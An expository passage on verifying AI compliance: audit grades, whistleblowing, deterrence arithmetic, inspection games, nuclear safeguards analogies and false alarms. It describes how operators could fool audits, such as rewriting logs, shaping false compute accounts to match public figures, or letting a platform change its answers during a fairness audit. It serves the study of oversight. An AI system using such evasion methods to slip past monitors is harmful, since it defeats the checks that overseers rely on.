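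An auditor under the Illinois law would score 2 for control, because the developer pays a separate firm. If she relied on ordinary logs that the developer could rewrite, she would score 1 for evidence, so her overall grade could be no higher than 1.

The protocol comes with a calculation of how often different audits would catch and report four kinds of fault that the audited system had missed. A regulator-appointed auditor who has separate tools but only the provider's logs catches 86% of one kind and 100% of another, both of which leave a trace in those logs. She catches none of the other two kinds, one of which is an operator rewriting the log. An internal team with separate tools and well-protected records catches at least 52% of every kind. An external firm that uses the same family of AI model as the audited system catches only 9% of three of the four kinds.

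The protocol's designers chose the parameters behind these percentages, so the figures are illustrative rather than empirical. They also show a flaw in the grade. The regulator's auditor and the internal team both get a 1, even though a violator who could choose the type of fault would always beat the auditor and would beat the internal team about half the time. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three ratings.

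None of the ratings covers completeness. A genuine file is evidence about only part of the original if the recording software cut it off at a size limit. Auditors are therefore supposed to state, for each important record, whether the observation finished and what it left out.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves, five monitor declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models or methods from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. This is an informal judgement, though both methods have long records in other fields. The US Securities and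 Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects thanks to their reports, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 5%, so silence has a B of about 20. This value depends heavily on the independence assumption. If there is also a 25% chance that loyalty or fear keeps everyone quiet, B falls to about 3.5.

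Scher also considers signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no banned research is under way. These would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. Five signatures add little if one employer can pressure all five signers.

Small projects are harder to find by any method. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two well-known language models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. For now, a secret project also needs scarce human experts, who might report it. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project may need only chips, and the auditor would lose many potential whistleblowers.

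Intelligence gathering is also mainly a tool for governments, and a commercial auditor is unlikely to see any intelligence from satellites or intercepts. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side watch the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbid interfering with them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten such bans on interference, all in treaties between two parties.

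### What the auditor already knows

An auditor's own knowledge can serve as an independent source. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this knowledge helps when an online platform gives the auditor different answers from those its users get. The platform's model makes yes-or-no decisions, and the auditor checks whether two groups of people receive "yes" equally often. A platform that would fail this test can change some of its answers during the audit.

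The auditor has her own examples with known correct answers. If the platform's answers differ from the correct ones by more than a tolerance, τ, she concludes that the platform has manipulated its answers. Whether she detects manipulation depends on τ and on δ, the distance between her correct answers and the nearest set of answers that would count as fair.

- If the platform knows what the auditor will treat as plausible, it can always find answers that are both fair and plausible. Detection is zero.
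- If δ = 0, her own examples are already perfectly fair. Making the platform's answers fair then moves them no further from hers, and detection is again zero, even if she has kept her examples secret.
- If δ = τ, every manipulation exceeds the tolerance and detection is 100%.

The last case has limited use because its tolerance is so tight that no fair set of answers would pass, and the auditor would accuse even a truly fair platform. Useful audits set a tolerance between the two extremes.

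In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues with US census data and photographs of celebrities, a platform could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the two groups. When they increased the auditor's examples from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a platform could hide shrank towards zero in only one of the four cases they plotted, judging whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so good models rarely disagree with the correct answers and the auditor can set a tight tolerance. In the other three cases, a platform could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 examples.

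The same reasoning applies to a compute claim. An electricity bill that the auditor gets from the supplier helps only if the operator's false account conflicts with it. A public figure helps less than a private one, because the operator can make its false account match the public figure.

### How much detection deters

All these sources may still leave the auditor well short of certainty. Her aim may be more modest, however: to make violations not worth attempting. Suppose an operator gains G from a violation that nobody detects and loses L, after subtracting anything it manages to keep, from one that the auditor detects. If the detection probability is d, the expected gain from cheating is

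(1 − d)G − dL

This is zero or negative when

d ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

If G = 10 and L = 90, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But violators would still pass the audit 90% of the time, so a pass has a B of only 1/0.9, or 1.11. An auditor who was 50% confident of compliance before the audit would be 52.6% confident after a pass.

The auditor's confidence has to come from the penalty, which raises her prior probability that an operator is complying. Suppose half of all operators would violate if there were no penalty, and the penalty deters nine in ten of them. Only 5% then violate, so her prior probability of compliance is 95%. A pass raises this to about 95.5%. She had nearly all of that confidence before she opened a file, and it is only as strong as her reasons for thinking that the penalty deters violations.

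Deterrence depends on the operator's own estimate of d. An operator that is 95% sure its fake will work puts the chance of detection at 5% or less, so L would have to be at least 19 times G to deter it. The full spoofers who limit B are therefore also the hardest violators to deter, provided they know how good their fakes are.

The Illinois fines look small by this measure. With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine alone deters only violations worth less than about $111,000. Even at 90%, it deters only violations worth less than $9 million, and the law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. Losing customers or contracts might well cost a developer more than the fine.

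### Covert adversaries

In cryptography, *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formalizes this idea for parties who want to calculate something together without revealing their private data to each other. Earlier protocols mostly assumed either that everyone followed the rules or that some would cheat by any means. The first assumption gives weak protection, and the second leads to inefficient protocols. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary is willing to cheat in any way, but would rather not let the others catch it.

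Their protocols have a deterrence factor, ε. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability p, the honest parties catch the cheat with probability at least ε × p. In one protocol, a party sends several encrypted copies of a program, and the other party opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and each input split into three random parts, ε is 1/2. With ten copies and ten parts, ε is about 0.9.

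Cheating can still succeed under Aumann and Lindell's definition. With ε = 1/2, a cheat may go undetected half the time and learn the other party's secrets. In some protocols, a cheat learns those secrets even when caught, though Aumann and Lindell also describe stronger protocols that prevent this.

An AI developer that trained a prohibited model may still have the model after the auditor finds out, so it matters whether the penalty includes taking the model away. If the gain from cheating is worth 10, the fine is 8 and the developer keeps the model, cheating is still worthwhile even when detection is certain. If the authorities also take the model away, a 56% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

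Catching a cheat is also of limited use if the honest party can't prove it to anyone else, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes as a drawback of the basic model. In *Calling out cheaters*, the honest party receives a certificate that it can show to a judge, and a malicious party can't forge one to frame somebody innocent. The certificate raises L, and the paper argues that even a small deterrence factor would then be enough. A signed commitment can do a similar job in an audit, because the auditor can show a court both the commitment and any later record from the operator that doesn't match it.

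### The inspection game

The detection probability has been fixed so far, but it depends on how often the auditor chooses to inspect. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants first to deter illegal activity and, failing that, to detect it as surely and as soon as possible. In the simplest version of the game, each side has two options. In this example, an inspection costs the auditor 1, always finds a violation and prevents its harm, and she loses 50 if she misses a violation.

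| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects | Operator 0, auditor −1 | Operator −90, auditor −1 |
| Auditor does not inspect | Operator 0, auditor 0 | Operator +10, auditor −50 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always inspects, the operator complies, so she could save money by not inspecting, but then the operator would violate. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The auditor inspects 10% of the time, which leaves the operator indifferent between complying and violating. The operator violates 2% of the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, because 2% of 50 equals the cost of an inspection.

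In this game, raising the penalty L from 90 to 990 saves the auditor money but doesn't improve compliance. She then needs to inspect only 1% of the time, and the operator still violates 2% of the time.

The inspector can do much better by announcing her inspection rate and sticking to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. At an announced rate of 11%, the operator loses 1 on average by violating, so it complies, and her expected loss falls from 1 to 0.11. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* likewise reports that the inspected party violates with positive probability if the inspector makes no announcement, but complies with certainty if she does.

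The inspector has to be bound to the inspection rate she announces, because once everyone complies she will be tempted to save the cost of inspecting. A legal duty to hold an annual audit helps with this. She should announce only the rate and keep the dates and samples secret. Her budget can also reveal when she won't inspect. If the operator knows that she can afford only one visit per calendar year and she comes in March, it knows she won't return before January.

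### Nuclear accounts that may be false

Nuclear inspectors have worked on these problems longer than anyone else. *Inspection games in arms control* describes studies from about 1961 to 1968 that used game theory to plan inspections under a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then shifted attention to material accountancy, and researchers had to add the statistics of measurement error. *Compliance Quantified*, by Avenhaus and Canty, combines game theory and statistics to plan how inspectors should verify the information a state reports.

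The accounts of a nuclear plant should balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, even at an honest plant, because of measurement errors. A large positive result is a warning, but a small one shows only that the figures agree with each other. A plant that has removed 8 kilograms can overstate its closing stock by the same amount, which brings the calculated amount of missing material to zero.

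Inspectors measure some of the stock themselves. Suppose a plant declares 260 containers of 2 kilograms each, but 8 kilograms are missing, and the inspector measures 60 containers chosen at random. The shortage could be concentrated in four empty containers or spread over 80 containers that are each 0.1 kilograms short.

If four are empty, she will recognise any she draws, but she has a 35% chance of drawing none. If 80 are slightly short, she will almost certainly draw several, though each shortfall could be a measurement error. To estimate the total shortfall, she can add up the differences between the declared weights and her own and multiply by 260/60. If each comparison has a random error of 0.1 kilograms, the estimate for an honest plant has a standard deviation of about 3.4 kilograms. If she sets the alarm level at 5.5 kilograms, she will have a 5% false-alarm rate and catch the plant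 about 75% of the time.

Averaging works here because the errors are independent. If the inspector had borrowed the plant's scales and they all read 0.1 kilograms too high, weighing more containers would not reveal the fault.

Compute accounting uses the same kind of balance as nuclear material accounting but lacks some of the physical constraints that support it. Uranium removed from a container still exists somewhere, and an inspector can weigh what remains months later. A finished computation leaves only files, which the operator can copy or delete. The independent measurement therefore has to happen while the chips are running, or the auditor has to rely on re-execution.

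Nuclear inspectors can't visit everywhere either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) combine an inspection game with a simulated enrichment plant to choose the best safeguards for a limited budget. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) is about how to divide inspections among states, with deterrence as the fundamental aim.

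### When penalties fail to deter

The deterrence formula assumes that every detected violation is penalized. If only one in five were, and the other violators kept their gains, d would have to be 50% instead of 10% in the example with G = 10 and L = 90.

There is good reason to doubt that penalties always follow cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. For AI, they propose that an unexplained reading should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would help start an investigation, but someone would still have to impose the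 penalty.

An operator may also doubt that the auditor can do the work. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector is functioning or constrained by a lack of capacity. Suppose a functioning inspector audits in 30% of periods and a constrained one in 5%, and the firm initially thinks the two are equally likely. It then expects an audit in 17.5% of periods. After five periods without one, it is 82% sure that the inspector is constrained and expects an audit in only 9.5% of periods, below the 10% needed in the example.

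Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads the firm to violate even when a functioning inspector is already making its maximum effort. A clean audit can interrupt this process because it shows that the inspector can still carry one out. A new profession of AI auditors, with few staff and no track record, would benefit from avoiding long runs of missed audits early on.

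The gain may also be enormous. If a state thought that a secret AI project would give it a decisive military advantage, G might be 1,000 with L still at 90, and d would have to be at least 92%. At the deterrence threshold, a pass has a B of 1 + G/L, which here is about 12. An audit that provides weak evidence can therefore deter cheating only when the penalty is large compared with the gain.

### False alarms

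Because most operators comply most of the time, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 operators, of whom 20 are violators. Her check catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest operators. This produces 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of the alarms are false.

Inspectors who see this every year may start to dismiss alarms. If they investigated only a quarter of them, the chance of catching a violator would fall from 80% to 20%. That would still deter an operator with G = 10 and L = 90, but not one with G = 30.

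Punishing every alarm would be no better. An honest operator would then lose L with probability a, the false-alarm rate, which makes compliance less attractive. Cheating fails to pay only when

d ≥ (G + aL) ÷ (G + L)

With a = 5%, the required detection probability rises from 10% to 14.5%. With a = 20%, it is 28%.

One remedy is to follow each alarm with a second, independent check. If it has the same error rates, about 13 of the 16 violators fail again, but only two or three of the 49 honest operators do. About 84% of double alarms are then real. However, overall detection drops from 80% to 64%, and the second check must not share whatever fault set off the first.

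*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book, points out that the inspector and the operator both want to avoid false alarms, so an honest operator has a reason to help trace the fault that caused one. Scher would use unreliable signals, such as lie-detector results, only to prompt further investigation. Designers of systems for checking AI chips want both sides to run trials beforehand to learn which faults are common. They also want the two sides to agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of error or cheating.

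A violator could still present its cheating as one of those common faults. The auditor can limit this by counting faults as well as explaining them. If honest operators fail 5% of checks for independent technical reasons, fewer than one in 100 of them will fail 12 or more checks out of 100. An operator that fails that many should face a full investigation, even if each excuse is plausible.
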